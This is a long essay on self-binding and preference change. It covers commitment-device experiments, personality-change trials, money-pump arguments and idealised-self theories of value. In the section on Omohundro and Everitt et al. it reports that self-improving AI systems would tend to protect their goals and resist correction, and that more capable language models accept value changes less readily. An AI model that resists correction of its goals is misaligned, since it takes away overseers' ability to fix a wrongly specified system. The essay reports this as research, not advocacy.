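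*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a field experiment in the Philippines with a bank account that clients could not draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so it added only the restriction. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank and a month later offered the account to 710 of them, picked at random. Of these, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group.

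The survey also tested for time inconsistency, in which a person's preferences reverse as a choice gets closer. Someone may prefer 200 pesos today to 250 in a month, but prefer 250 pesos in seven months to 200 in six. After six months, he will want to take the 200 pesos instead of waiting. People who foresee this have a reason to restrict their own later choices. Women whose answers showed this pattern were more likely to open the account, which is good evidence that some clients were guarding against their own future wishes. Others may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives who ask for loans.

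A later trial in the same country had less encouraging results. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 42 per cent of people accepted an account that restricted withdrawals, and 27 per cent accepted a plan that committed them to regular instalments. But 55 per cent of those on the instalment plan defaulted and paid the penalty they had agreed to. The research paper, also called *When Commitment Fails*, suggests that many clients only partly understood their own weakness, so they wanted a commitment but chose penalties too small to hold them to it. Those who understood themselves better were more cautious about signing up. So some people who refuse a commitment device may know themselves better than some who accept one.

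In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) raised a more serious doubt about what acceptance shows. They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that restricted their choices or penalised them but brought no financial gain. A member might choose between $80 outright and $80 only if he went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. Anyone interested only in money would take the $80 outright. Many members took the conditional payment, and they did exercise more. On the face of it, they wanted to become people who go to the gym and were willing to risk money to do it.

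But members who were more time-inconsistent, or thought they were, were hardly more likely than others to sign. Many also accepted contracts that rewarded them for going to the gym *less*, and people who took one kind of contract tended to take the other. It is hard to find an ideal that would explain both choices. Some members may have misjudged the contracts' value, and others may have felt that signing was polite or virtuous when a researcher offered.

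Carrera and colleagues also gave some members information that made them more aware of their time inconsistency. This reduced demand for the contracts, whereas it should have increased demand if people sign because they know they are weak. Overconfidence can explain the result. Suppose a member thinks the extra push to exercise is worth $15, and expects to fulfil the contract nine times out of ten. He expects the contract to cost him 0.1 × $80 = $8 on average, so he signs. If his real chance is only 60 per cent, it costs him 0.4 × $80 = $32, and he would be better off not signing. Once he learns how often he misses his targets, he stops signing, though he may want to exercise as much as ever. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left members worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have produced the same average change more efficiently.

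Their results weaken the case that accepting a commitment device proves a second-order preference. They don't overturn the savings trial, where answers to the time questions helped predict who signed up, at least among women.

### Limits on social media

A device that is cheap and easy to undo avoids some of these problems. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) let people set daily time limits for each app on their phones. The experiment had 1,933 participants, according to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). Some could override a limit immediately or after waiting up to 20 minutes, and others had to wait until the next day. Nobody paid them to set a limit or fined them for passing it. Access to the limits reduced participants' use of six social media and browsing apps by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, according to REDEF's *Economists know how to break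 your phone addiction*.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day. On this estimate, the limits removed less than half of the use that people would rather avoid. The estimate depends on the model, but Allcott and colleagues also found that people are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so we should expect them to set limits that are too loose.

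In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These participants kept using it less after the payments stopped. Cutting down seems to have weakened the desire itself, much as Pascal expected that behaving like a believer would in time bring belief. Participants appeared to largely overlook this way of changing what they wanted when they made their choices.

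### Deliberate changes of personality

In a study by Hudson and colleagues, students chose traits to work on. Each week, a website offered them small challenges to help them change those traits, such as introducing themselves to someone new or arriving five minutes early for a class. The students accepted up to four challenges at a time and later reported how often they had completed them. They also rated their own personalities every week for up to 15 weeks.

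Accepting a challenge didn't predict any change, but completing challenges did. A student who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to rise by 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. A student who completed none could expect to fall slightly. Results were similar for conscientiousness and emotional stability. The estimate for agreeableness was almost as large but much less certain, because so few students had chosen to work on it. Completing more openness challenges was associated with a small decline in openness.

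Students who accepted many challenges but completed few declined in their ratings compared with their peers. Perhaps they learned something unwelcome about themselves by failing, as people do by giving in to temptation in Dal Bó and Terviö's model of self-esteem. Or perhaps a bad semester both kept them from the challenges and lowered their ratings. The psychology writer Jarrett points out that the design can't establish that the challenges caused the changes. A student who was becoming more outgoing anyway would have found it easier to talk to strangers.

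Randomised trials deal with this problem better. In Hudson and Fraley's *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), students who set themselves weekly goals changed more than a control group in one of two experiments. The largest trial, described in Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues' *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (2021), had 1,523 participants. Each chose a trait to increase or decrease, then used a smartphone app for three months. A chatbot talked to them twice a day, set them tasks and gave them feedback. The most popular goals, each chosen by about a quarter of participants, were to feel fewer negative emotions, to be more conscientious and to be more extraverted.

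People who wanted to increase a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it by the end, and those who wanted to decrease one rated themselves 0.58 lower. Ratings from friends, relatives and partners rose by 0.35 for traits people wanted to increase, but showed no reliable change for traits people wanted to decrease. These changes were still present three months after the coaching stopped.

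The observers' ratings are the best evidence that the changes were more than wishful thinking, though many observers probably knew that the person was trying to change. It makes sense that they saw the increases more clearly than the decreases, since a husband can see that his wife goes out more but may not know that she worries less. The comparison with untreated people is weaker than the size of the trial suggests, because the control group waited only four weeks before starting the app. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, a later analysis of the same data, reports that the control group showed no change towards their goals during the wait.

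More recent trials have followed people for longer or used different measures. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults* (Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports on 165 people in Heidelberg who attended eight weekly sessions on handling stress and getting on with others. Participants rated themselves from 1 to 5.

| Self-rating | Before | After eight weeks | A year later |
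|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, younger adults | 2.86 | 3.22 | 3.24 |
| Emotional stability, older adults | 2.85 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Extraversion, younger adults | 3.21 | 3.44 | 3.29 |
| Extraversion, older adults | 3.21 | 3.37 | 3.29 |

The gains in emotional stability lasted a year, while about half or more of the gain in extraversion disappeared. Only 100 of the 165 participants completed the final questionnaire, and the figures don't include a comparison with untreated people.

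Küchler and colleagues also gave participants a reaction-time test of how readily they associated themselves with words such as "calm" and "talkative". Their scores rose for extraversion but not for emotional stability, the trait they thought had improved most. Such tests are crude, so the participants may have been right. But people who have spent eight weeks and some of their own money on becoming calmer have a motive to say they are. Their answers may partly describe an ideal self, as answers about churchgoing do.

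A smaller trial tested an app combined with coaching to increase conscientiousness in older adults and people with multiple sclerosis. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports a gain of 0.93 standard deviations among those who used the program and no change among those on the waiting list. Only 44 people completed the trial, so the true effect could be much smaller.

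People who try to change without help do worse. The University of Arizona's *Want to Change Your Personality?* describes a study that asked students and a sample of the general public what they wanted to change about themselves, then gave them no help. The students had not achieved their goals after six months, nor had the public sample after a year.

Even the successful trials mostly do not address Lewis's problem. A shy man who has introduced himself to thirty strangers can truthfully say he has become more outgoing, but he may still dread every introduction. The questionnaires measure what people are like, and only occasionally what they enjoy or want.

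### Why so many people decline

Of the eligible people who inquired about the Heidelberg course, 64 per cent never enrolled. They had completed a screening questionnaire, so they presumably had some interest in changing. But the course took two hours a week, charged a fee of up to €80 that participants could get back, and might involve a wait before starting. Küchler and colleagues don't report why people didn't enroll. For most offers of this kind, we have to infer the reasons from how refusals vary with what is offered.

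Many of the people who want to change their personality but don't try are probably held back by doubt that they can. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The participants rated the Big Five as changing less than almost everything else on the list, including self-esteem, health and how much people socialise. Wright and colleagues then examined surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries, and found that the traits changed about as much as most of the other characteristics, and sometimes more. People who believe that personality is fixed will see little point in taking a course to change theirs, however much they dislike it.

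Most of the people in those surveys were simply getting older, so the results don't show that the doubters are wrong about deliberate change. The surveys are also a reason to be wary of the more impressive trial results. Average conscientiousness rose by 0.48 standard deviations between the ages of 15 and 90, and Stieger and colleagues' participants reported gains of about that size in three months. Someone who is trying hard can change faster than the average person who isn't, but it seems unlikely that a chatbot could produce a lifetime's worth of change in three months. The smaller figure from friends and family is easier to believe.

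Doubts about commitment devices are often reasonable. Many savers in the later Philippine trial paid penalties without benefiting, and gym members lost interest in contracts when they learnt more about themselves. Few Louisiana couples chose covenant marriage, perhaps partly out of similar caution. By contrast, social media users made real use of free limits that they could easily remove. If weak second-order preferences were the main obstacle, the risk of the offer should have mattered less.

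Fear of becoming someone else explains less. It may well be why people refuse a pill for kindness, but it isn't why anyone refuses a savings account. The fear also seems to depend heavily on how people picture the change. Wright and colleagues suggest that people may see successful self-help as uncovering who they were all along, in which case it wouldn't feel like a change of personality. This fear shouldn't be an obstacle for someone like the father, who already thinks that the man who shouts isn't really him.

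The simplest explanation for why so few of Gander and Wagner's participants chose to work on kindness or fairness is that their wish to be kinder was weak, especially as people had already given moral strengths lower ratings when they could ask for as many changes as they liked. Doubt and fear don't easily explain the result, because the participants had all agreed to eight weeks of training, so they can't have thought it was useless, and nobody was offering them drugs. They might have believed that kindness is harder to learn than self-regulation, but there is no obvious reason to think so. The result may exaggerate how weak the wish is, because each person could choose only one strength and the programme was advertised as a way to increase well-being. Someone who mainly wanted to treat other people more fairly would have had little reason to sign up.

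## Would the power to rewrite its preferences make an agent more consistent?

The courses, contracts and apps that people turn down are weak and uncertain tools for changing preferences. Someone who could delete a craving or acquire a love of prayer at will would have fewer excuses for not changing. They might use this power to want what they wished they wanted, but they could also become consistent by getting rid of the wish.

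When his argument with Yudkowsky got stuck on what "want" should mean, Hanson (2003) asked three other questions in *The End of Hypocrisy?* How far will people or their descendants reduce their hypocrisy? If they do, will they move towards their present ideals or their present conduct? Would that be good? He used "hypocrisy" to mean professing high ideals while following them mainly under social pressure, usually without noticing the conflict.

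The last question has no general answer, because some ideals are terrible. Hanson mentions people whose ideals are racial purity or uncompromising revenge on old enemies. A man who says he despises foreigners but treats his foreign neighbours kindly would become a worse person if he lived up to his ideal.

Hanson considered three ways to reduce hypocrisy. One is preaching, which people have long tried with little success. He saw little sign that even those who best understand self-deception had become less hypocritical. Another is to make conduct easier to observe, perhaps even by letting people see one another's thoughts. He warned that this might increase hypocrisy on some issues, presumably because people who can't hide a forbidden thought have more reason to deceive themselves about it. The third is to let democracy control much more of life. One vote hardly ever changes a result, so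 people can vote for their ideals while giving up almost nothing, and the law would then hold them to those ideals. Competition between countries might limit this if some ideals were expensive, but a world government would have no competitors.

None of these methods directly changes what a person wants. Someone who could change their wants directly would have to choose which ones to change.

### Removing the temptation or the ideal

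Suppose a married man is attracted to a colleague and believes he should desire only his wife. He has two pills. Pill A would remove the attraction, and pill B would remove that belief. Unlike any attachment drug now available, both are certain to work.

He would choose one pill if he went by his appetite and another if he went by his ideal. The table shows each pill's score on both measures, with his present condition counted as 0, and the combined scores under two sets of weights.

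| Choice | Score by appetite | Score by ideal | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: remove the attraction | −5 | +8 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| B: remove the ideal | +5 | −10 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Take neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If his appetite has a weight of 0.6, pill A is worth 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 8 = 0.2, so he takes it and becomes the husband he wanted to be. If his appetite has a weight of 0.7, he takes pill B and stops minding. If side effects or a fear of becoming someone else lower the value of either pill by 0.5, pill A is worth −0.3 and pill B −1.5 under the first set of weights, so he takes neither and stays as conflicted as before.

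He might take neither pill even if both were free. Pill A is worth taking only if the weight of his appetite is below about 0.62, and pill B only if it is above about 0.67. Between these figures, he would rather keep both the attraction and the ideal than lose either. A cost of 0.5 widens this range to 0.58–0.70. So even complete control over his preferences wouldn't guarantee an end to his hypocrisy.

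Either pill would make his first-order and second-order preferences agree. After pill A, he would desire only his wife and be glad of it, while after pill B, he would desire his colleague and have no objection. He would also refuse to switch afterwards, since the faithful man would still score losing his ideal at −10 and the untroubled man would still score losing his attraction at −5. He would be happy with either choice later, so his later happiness can't tell us which pill he should take.

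The weights may also change from day to day. After church on Sunday, his appetite might have a weight of 0.5, which makes pill A worth 1.5 and pill B −2.5. At an office party on Thursday, it might have a weight of 0.8, which makes pill A worth −2.4 and pill B worth 2. If the pills' effects are irreversible, his character for the rest of his life could depend on which day someone offers them.

Watson would say the attraction should count only as far as the man values satisfying it. That may be good advice, but Hanson was asking what people will do, and people often act on desires they don't value. Hanson also thought people's ideals vary more than their actions do. If so, a population that took pill A might behave in more varied ways, while one that took pill B would behave much as it does now.

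### Omohundro's argument

The best-known argument that self-modification leads to internal consistency comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems able to improve themselves would come to act approximately like the rational agents of economic theory, and that almost all of them would protect their goals from change. He presented this as a tendency that designers would have to counteract.

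The argument relies on money pumps. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. She lives in Chicago and will pay $50 to move to a city she prefers. She pays to move to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. She has spent $150 to end up where she started, and after ten rounds she has lost $1,500. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson uses cases like this to argue that such preferences are irrational, because even someone who knows all the offers in advance pays for something she could have kept for free.

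Such mistakes already put an agent at a disadvantage in business and in natural selection, but only when a competitor is currently exploiting them. Omohundro thought that a self-improving system would look for and remove every weakness it might have, if doing so was "not too expensive". So if the woman expects to lose $150 to her circular preferences over her lifetime and correcting them would cost $1,000, she should leave them alone.

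Omohundro expected self-improving systems to correct their mistakes but preserve their goals. If a system that values books acquires the goal of burning them, everything it does from then on may work against what it values now. It therefore has a reason to make its goals explicit and to check that no improvement to itself changes them by accident.

He allowed for a few exceptions. If storing a goal takes up a lot of memory, the system might delete the parts it expects never to use. It might also start to value revenge and let its enemies know, to deter them. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he added that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed.

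Removing circular preferences doesn't determine where the woman should live. She prefers Chicago to Memphis, Memphis to New York, and New York to Chicago, and reversing any one of these preferences breaks the circle. If she reverses the first, Memphis ranks highest; if the second, New York; if the third, Chicago. Each ranking would protect her equally well, so to choose among them she has to know which of her preferences is the mistake.

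The married man has no circular preferences, but his changes of heart could still cost him money. Suppose he pays $50 every Sunday to move to an office away from his colleague, and $50 every Thursday to move back. After 50 weeks he has spent $5,000 and is in the office he started in. Either pill would stop the losses, so they give him a reason to settle the conflict, but not to settle it in favour of his wife.

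### Preferences that nobody can exploit

Some preferences that break the rules of utility theory may be safe from exploitation. The theory requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, an agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can leave some options unranked without becoming exploitable.

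His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still have no preference if we add a dollar to the egg. This shows that she hasn't ranked the two, because if she were indifferent between them, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg.

A trader could try to exploit this. He offers her the album for her egg, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer the egg. Then he offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar, and she may accept again because she doesn't prefer the album. She now has her egg back but has lost a dollar. But she could have refused the second trade. Thornley proposes that she refuse any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has traded away the egg, she won't pay a dollar to get it back. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows which trades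 are coming and can plan for them, the policy protects her without requiring her to act against a preference.

Other philosophers disagree. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, holds that incomplete preferences do expose people to money pumps. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also suspects that the argument for completeness works when the aim is to predict how an AI system will behave. Thornley's policy seems to keep the woman from losing her dollar, but it requires her to remember what she has turned down, so a forgetful agent would be easier to exploit.

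If Thornley is right, the married man's conflict may be more stable than it appears in the table. The table works only if he can measure his attraction and his ideal on a common scale. He may have no such scale, and so no preference between losing the attraction and staying as he is. As long as he follows Thornley's policy, nobody can use this lack of preference to take his money, so he has no financial reason to form one.

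Bales argues that the case for utility maximisation fails for a different reason. The theory also requires continuity, which roughly means that a large enough chance of something better should outweigh a small enough risk of something worse. A devoted husband breaks this rule if he would like a better job in another city but won't accept any risk, however tiny, that moving there would lead him into an affair. If he already faced such a risk, he would pay a penny to remove it, even if it was one in a billion. Paying may be excessive, but he gets something he wants for his penny, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. Avoiding exploitation therefore doesn't require anyone to give up an absolute ideal.

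Omohundro's claim was about artificial agents, and researchers have begun to test whether AI models have coherent preferences. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. More capable models made fewer circular choices, and their choices fitted a single ranking better. They also tended to be less accepting of changes to their values. These results give some support to both parts of Omohundro's prediction. But the same year, Ariba Khan and colleagues found that small differences in how researchers ask models about values can change the answers. Forcing a choice also makes it hard to tell whether a model ranks two outcomes equally or has no ranking of them. And these models became more coherent because developers trained them on more data with more computing power, whereas Omohundro was describing systems that find and correct their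 own incoherence.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Whether Omohundro is right that agents will protect their goals depends on how the agents evaluate the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the claim holds in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. In their model, an agent can replace its utility function at any step, and it then uses the new one to choose its actions.

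Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it change its utility function so that every situation counts as a perfect success. Suppose it has 100 games to play and will win 60 if it keeps its goal. If it uses the bug, it will stop trying and win only 5. They distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the change differently.

| Kind of agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change it |
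|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it will play worse | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, it will modify itself only in ways that leave it acting as well as before, judged by its original utility function.

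The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software so that losses look like wins. And if the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it will protect that goal too and resist correction.

A person can reason like the hedonistic agent. If the married man takes pill B because he won't feel guilty afterwards, he is judging the result by the values the pill will give him. An affair without guilt is no better by his present ideal than an affair with guilt, and may be worse.

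The proof also doesn't apply to most of the people in earlier examples, because Everitt and colleagues assume that utility depends on what the agent does and observes in the world, not on which utility function it has. That assumption doesn't fit Lewis, because one of the things he valued was praying with delight. He would still change himself even if he could foresee every consequence and judged them all by his present values.

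Omohundro considered agents that care about their own preferences. His example was a system whose only goal is for its stored utility function to have the value zero, which it can best achieve by rewriting that function. He called this case very obscure. It may be in artificial systems, but people commonly care about their own preferences. Lewis could change what he enjoyed while keeping his deeper aim of loving God, and the change would serve that aim. A person can therefore protect their goals and improve themselves at the same time, provided they know which preferences to protect.

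In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents whose desires are selected at random from all possible desires. He found that rational choice makes them somewhat more likely to preserve their desires than chance alone would. But he also describes an agent that can achieve its goal only by changing it. The agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left. The agent can never press the left button if it protects its goal, but it will press it on every other turn if it lets the goal change.

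### What reasoning can repair

People can think about their preferences, even though they can't rewrite them at will. Economists often assume that a person who thinks carefully enough will end up with rational preferences. *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2019) tests this assumption mathematically, using the philosopher John Broome's account of reasoning.

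Broome describes reasoning as a conscious process in which a person forms a new attitude from existing ones by following a rule. If I intend to swim and believe that swimming requires undressing, I form an intention to undress. Each step adds an attitude without removing any. Dietrich and colleagues then asked which requirements of rationality a person could meet by reasoning this way.

Some requirements of rationality have the form "if you have these attitudes, you must also have that one". If Ruth prefers a novel to a crossword and a crossword to a walk, she should prefer a novel to a walk. Dietrich and colleagues proved that, for any theory of rationality, people can meet all its requirements of this form by reasoning, without making consistent attitudes inconsistent.

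Other requirements forbid certain combinations of attitudes, such as preferring a novel to a walk and also a walk to a novel. No set of reasoning rules can guarantee that a person meets such a requirement, because reasoning can only add attitudes. Someone who already has all the attitudes in a forbidden combination will still have them when she finishes reasoning.

Reasoning may even make an agent less consistent. The fickle woman, for example, prefers a novel to a crossword, a crossword to a walk and a walk to a novel. From the first two preferences, she can infer that she should prefer a novel to a walk, which contradicts the third. If she continues in this way, she will come to prefer each pastime to both of the others.

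Completeness is also difficult. A woman who hasn't ranked a novel against a crossword could adopt the rule of always preferring the novel. But if she already prefers a crossword to a walk and a walk to a novel, the rule gives her circular preferences. Rules can fill every gap of this kind, but Dietrich and colleagues proved that in almost any plausible theory of rationality, such rules will sometimes make consistent attitudes inconsistent.

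A similar difficulty affects choices between equally good options. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose either. Broome answers that the donkey can reason its way to either bale and is free to choose which. Dietrich and colleagues point out that this reasoning wouldn't stop the donkey from forming both intentions, and that the donkey couldn't then use reasoning to drop one. Someone who found two ways of correcting their circular preferences equally good would be in the same position.

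These results fit Lewis's experience, since reasoning that he ought to enjoy prayer didn't remove his reluctance. Broome thinks that automatic mental processes usually clear up contradictions that reasoning can't. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that reasoning can assist these processes by undermining the grounds for an attitude, producing a conflicting attitude that keeps the old one from renewing itself, or bringing a conscious belief into conflict with an unconscious one, which then fades. But this help is unreliable. The woman in Watson's example still recoiled from divorce after she had stopped thinking it wrong.

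Philosophers who think that reasoning can remove attitudes directly will reject Broome's account, and Dietrich and colleagues accept that their negative results would then disappear. A person able to rewrite their preferences could delete one member of a forbidden combination even if reasoning could not. They would still have to decide which one, since deleting any of them would satisfy the requirement.

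### The murder pill

An agent that has decided which preferences to change may prefer to proceed in small steps, checking the result each time. The danger is that the agent making each check already has slightly different preferences from the one that began. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* with a fable about Gandhi.

Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Then he hears of a standing offer of $1 million each time he takes a weaker pill, which would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he would still be extremely peaceful and could give the money to charity.

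Suppose Gandhi is offered pills that each pay him $1 million and remove 1 per cent of his original reluctance to kill. He is willing to take five but no more. After five, however, he is only 95 per cent as reluctant as he was, and he doesn't mind falling to 90 per cent, although the original Gandhi would have. If he keeps accepting five more pills in this way, he will have no reluctance left after 100. He will have $100 million and will be killing people in the streets of Delhi. He will have taken every pill voluntarily, approving each time of what he was about to become.

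Alexander's solution is a commitment device. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He has to do this before he takes any pills, because once he is down to 95 per cent, he would rather set the limit at 90.

Perfect foresight would protect Gandhi even without an oath. Suppose that at every level he accepts a fall of up to five points and can predict exactly what his later selves will do. At 5 per cent, he would go down to 0. At 6 per cent, he knows that one more pill will lead all the way to 0, a fall of six points, so he stops. From 7 to 11 per cent, he can therefore take pills knowing that he will stop at 6. But at 12 per cent, another pill would lead him down to 6, so he stops there. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 18, 24 and every other multiple of six up to 96. The original Gandhi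 takes four pills, collects $4 million and remains at 96 per cent.

So the disaster happens only if he fails to look far enough ahead, as we would expect from Everitt and colleagues' result. But this protection is fragile, because each stopping point depends on the one below it, all the way down to 0. If Gandhi misjudges how much change a later self will accept, he may go past the point where he expected to stop. Real people are much worse at predicting their later selves, so they have more use for an oath.

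The married man could also reverse his choice in small steps. Suppose his appetite starts with a weight of 0.6, so he would remove his attraction. Every few months he decides to be slightly less hard on himself, which raises the weight by 0.02. After four decisions it is 0.68. Pill B is now worth 0.2 and pill A −0.84, so he would remove his ideal instead, a choice that would have appalled him at the start.

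Small steps can lead towards an ideal too. A man who wishes he were more devout might increase his devotion a little each year, with each new self wanting slightly more, until he leaves his wife and children for a monastery. He would have refused that life if someone had offered it to him at the start.

However, the first self's refusal isn't always a good guide. A slaveholder's son who gave up one prejudice a year might eventually help slaves escape, which his younger self would have thought criminal. He would have moved as far from his original values as Gandhi did, but we would be glad that no friend had stopped him.

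## Should the wishes of an idealised self count for more than actual ones?

Gandhi after a hundred pills and the slaveholder's son after losing his prejudices both hold values that their younger selves would have rejected. To say that only one of them improved, we need a standard other than what each man wanted at the start or at the end. Some philosophers use the wishes of an idealised self, the person one would be with fuller information, clearer thought or a better character. Yudkowsky used this kind of test against Hanson in 2003, appealing to what people would want if they thought things through.

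### Advice from someone who knows everything

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, used an idealised self to define what is good for a person. A man's idealised self has all the facts about his body, history and circumstances, a perfect imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. What is good for the man is what this idealised self would want himself to want if he were back in his ordinary condition. This can differ from what the idealised self wants for himself as he is, because his needs have changed. He no longer wants to learn, since he already knows everything, but he might well want his ignorant self to want to.

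Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, however unappetising. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and recovers. Railton says Tad did better because his wants matched his interests more closely. He adds that facts about Lonnie's body make clear liquids good for him, and that the informed Lonnie's opinion only reflects those facts.

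The informed self's advice is a preference about preferences, but the adviser needn't be a better person than the one he advises. A bully who learned everything might still want to be a more effective bully. Railton accepts that some people may need unappealing things in order to flourish. He would call a cruel desire morally bad without ruling out that satisfying it could be good for the person who has it.

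Good advice doesn't necessarily change what someone wants. Railton expects a man who already doubts one of his desires to doubt it more once he learns that his informed self would rather he didn't have it. But the desire may persist, as it does in Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

### Desiring to desire

In his 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis gave second-order desires a more direct role. He argued that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. In his account, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we can imagine fully and vividly what having it would be like.

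C. S. Lewis had little desire to pray but wanted a stronger one, so by this definition he valued prayer. To find out whether prayer was a value for him, he would have to imagine a life of eager prayer in detail, including the early mornings and the things he would give up. It would be a value for him if he still wanted to want that life, but not if he found that he only liked the thought of being devout.

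The definition also fits people who have lost their desires. A depressed man may see that an evening with friends would be good but have no wish to go. If he wants to want to go, then by this definition he still values his friends' company. Michael Smith discusses such loss of desire in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston where David Lewis's paper first appeared.

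Frankfurt's physician is a harder case for the definition. He wants to want a drug so that he can understand his patients, but it would be odd to say he values the drug. The definition works better if it covers only the desires that people want for their own sake. Smith later raised a deeper problem when he asked why anyone who bases value on desire should pick second-order desires over whichever desire is strongest. Watson had already asked Frankfurt much the same question.

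### Why improve on actual desires?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why theories that base value on desires should appeal to idealised desires rather than actual ones. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to match the real time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't make it wrong. Likewise, if desires are what make things good, better-informed desires can't be more accurate, because there is no separate fact about goodness for them to match.

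Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replied that an idealised self's wishes can be more accurate about the thing desired. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. Sobel compares idealisation to a careful taste test. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a tester might vary the order of the samples and have the person cleanse their palate between them, without having any opinion about which flavour ought to win.

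There is good reason to give the idealised self more information, but that reason does not justify giving it a better character. A father who shouts at his children may already know exactly what his shouting is like. We would need another reason to imagine him as more patient, and the obvious one is that he wants to be patient. But that assumes his second-order preference deserves more weight than his temper, and the idealised self was supposed to help us decide whether it does.

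### Comparing every possible life

Sobel had himself attacked these theories in 1994. To advise someone on how to live, a fully informed self would need to know what each possible life would be like from the inside. In Sobel's example, a person's first kiss could happen in many ways, but a self that had already tried a few could not experience another as someone who had never been kissed.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper, describes two ways around this. The adviser could live one life after another and remember them all, but then he would come to each new life with too much experience. Or he could forget each life before starting the next. He would then experience every life freshly, but his judgements at different times might conflict, and he would need another way to decide which was right.

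Connie Rosati made a related argument in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, explains it by comparing the choice between two ways of life with the choice between two flavours of ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change what one likes, but a life spent ignoring other people's feelings dulls the sensitivity needed to appreciate a life of close attention to them. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that he might have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

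Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He suggests a more modest standard, on which the adviser knows only as much as the actual person could. Gwern's main reply is that Sobel asks for an adviser who never makes a mistake, which no ethical theory could provide. Stephen Campbell argued in 2006 that a ranking of lives, like our rankings of ice cream, can be accurate without being perfectly precise.

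These replies are enough for cases like Lonnie's, since nobody has to live every possible life to know that milk is bad for a dehydrated man. They help less when someone is choosing between marriage and a monastery. He may mainly need to know what each life would feel like, and a rough idea of that may not be enough to decide.

### Why listen to a stranger?

Even if a perfect adviser is possible, the person being advised might see no reason to listen. Rosati imagines someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, her informed self must have empathy, which she herself may lack. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order chocolate pie just because she learns that an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, says that desire-based theories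 start from the intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be alien to that person.

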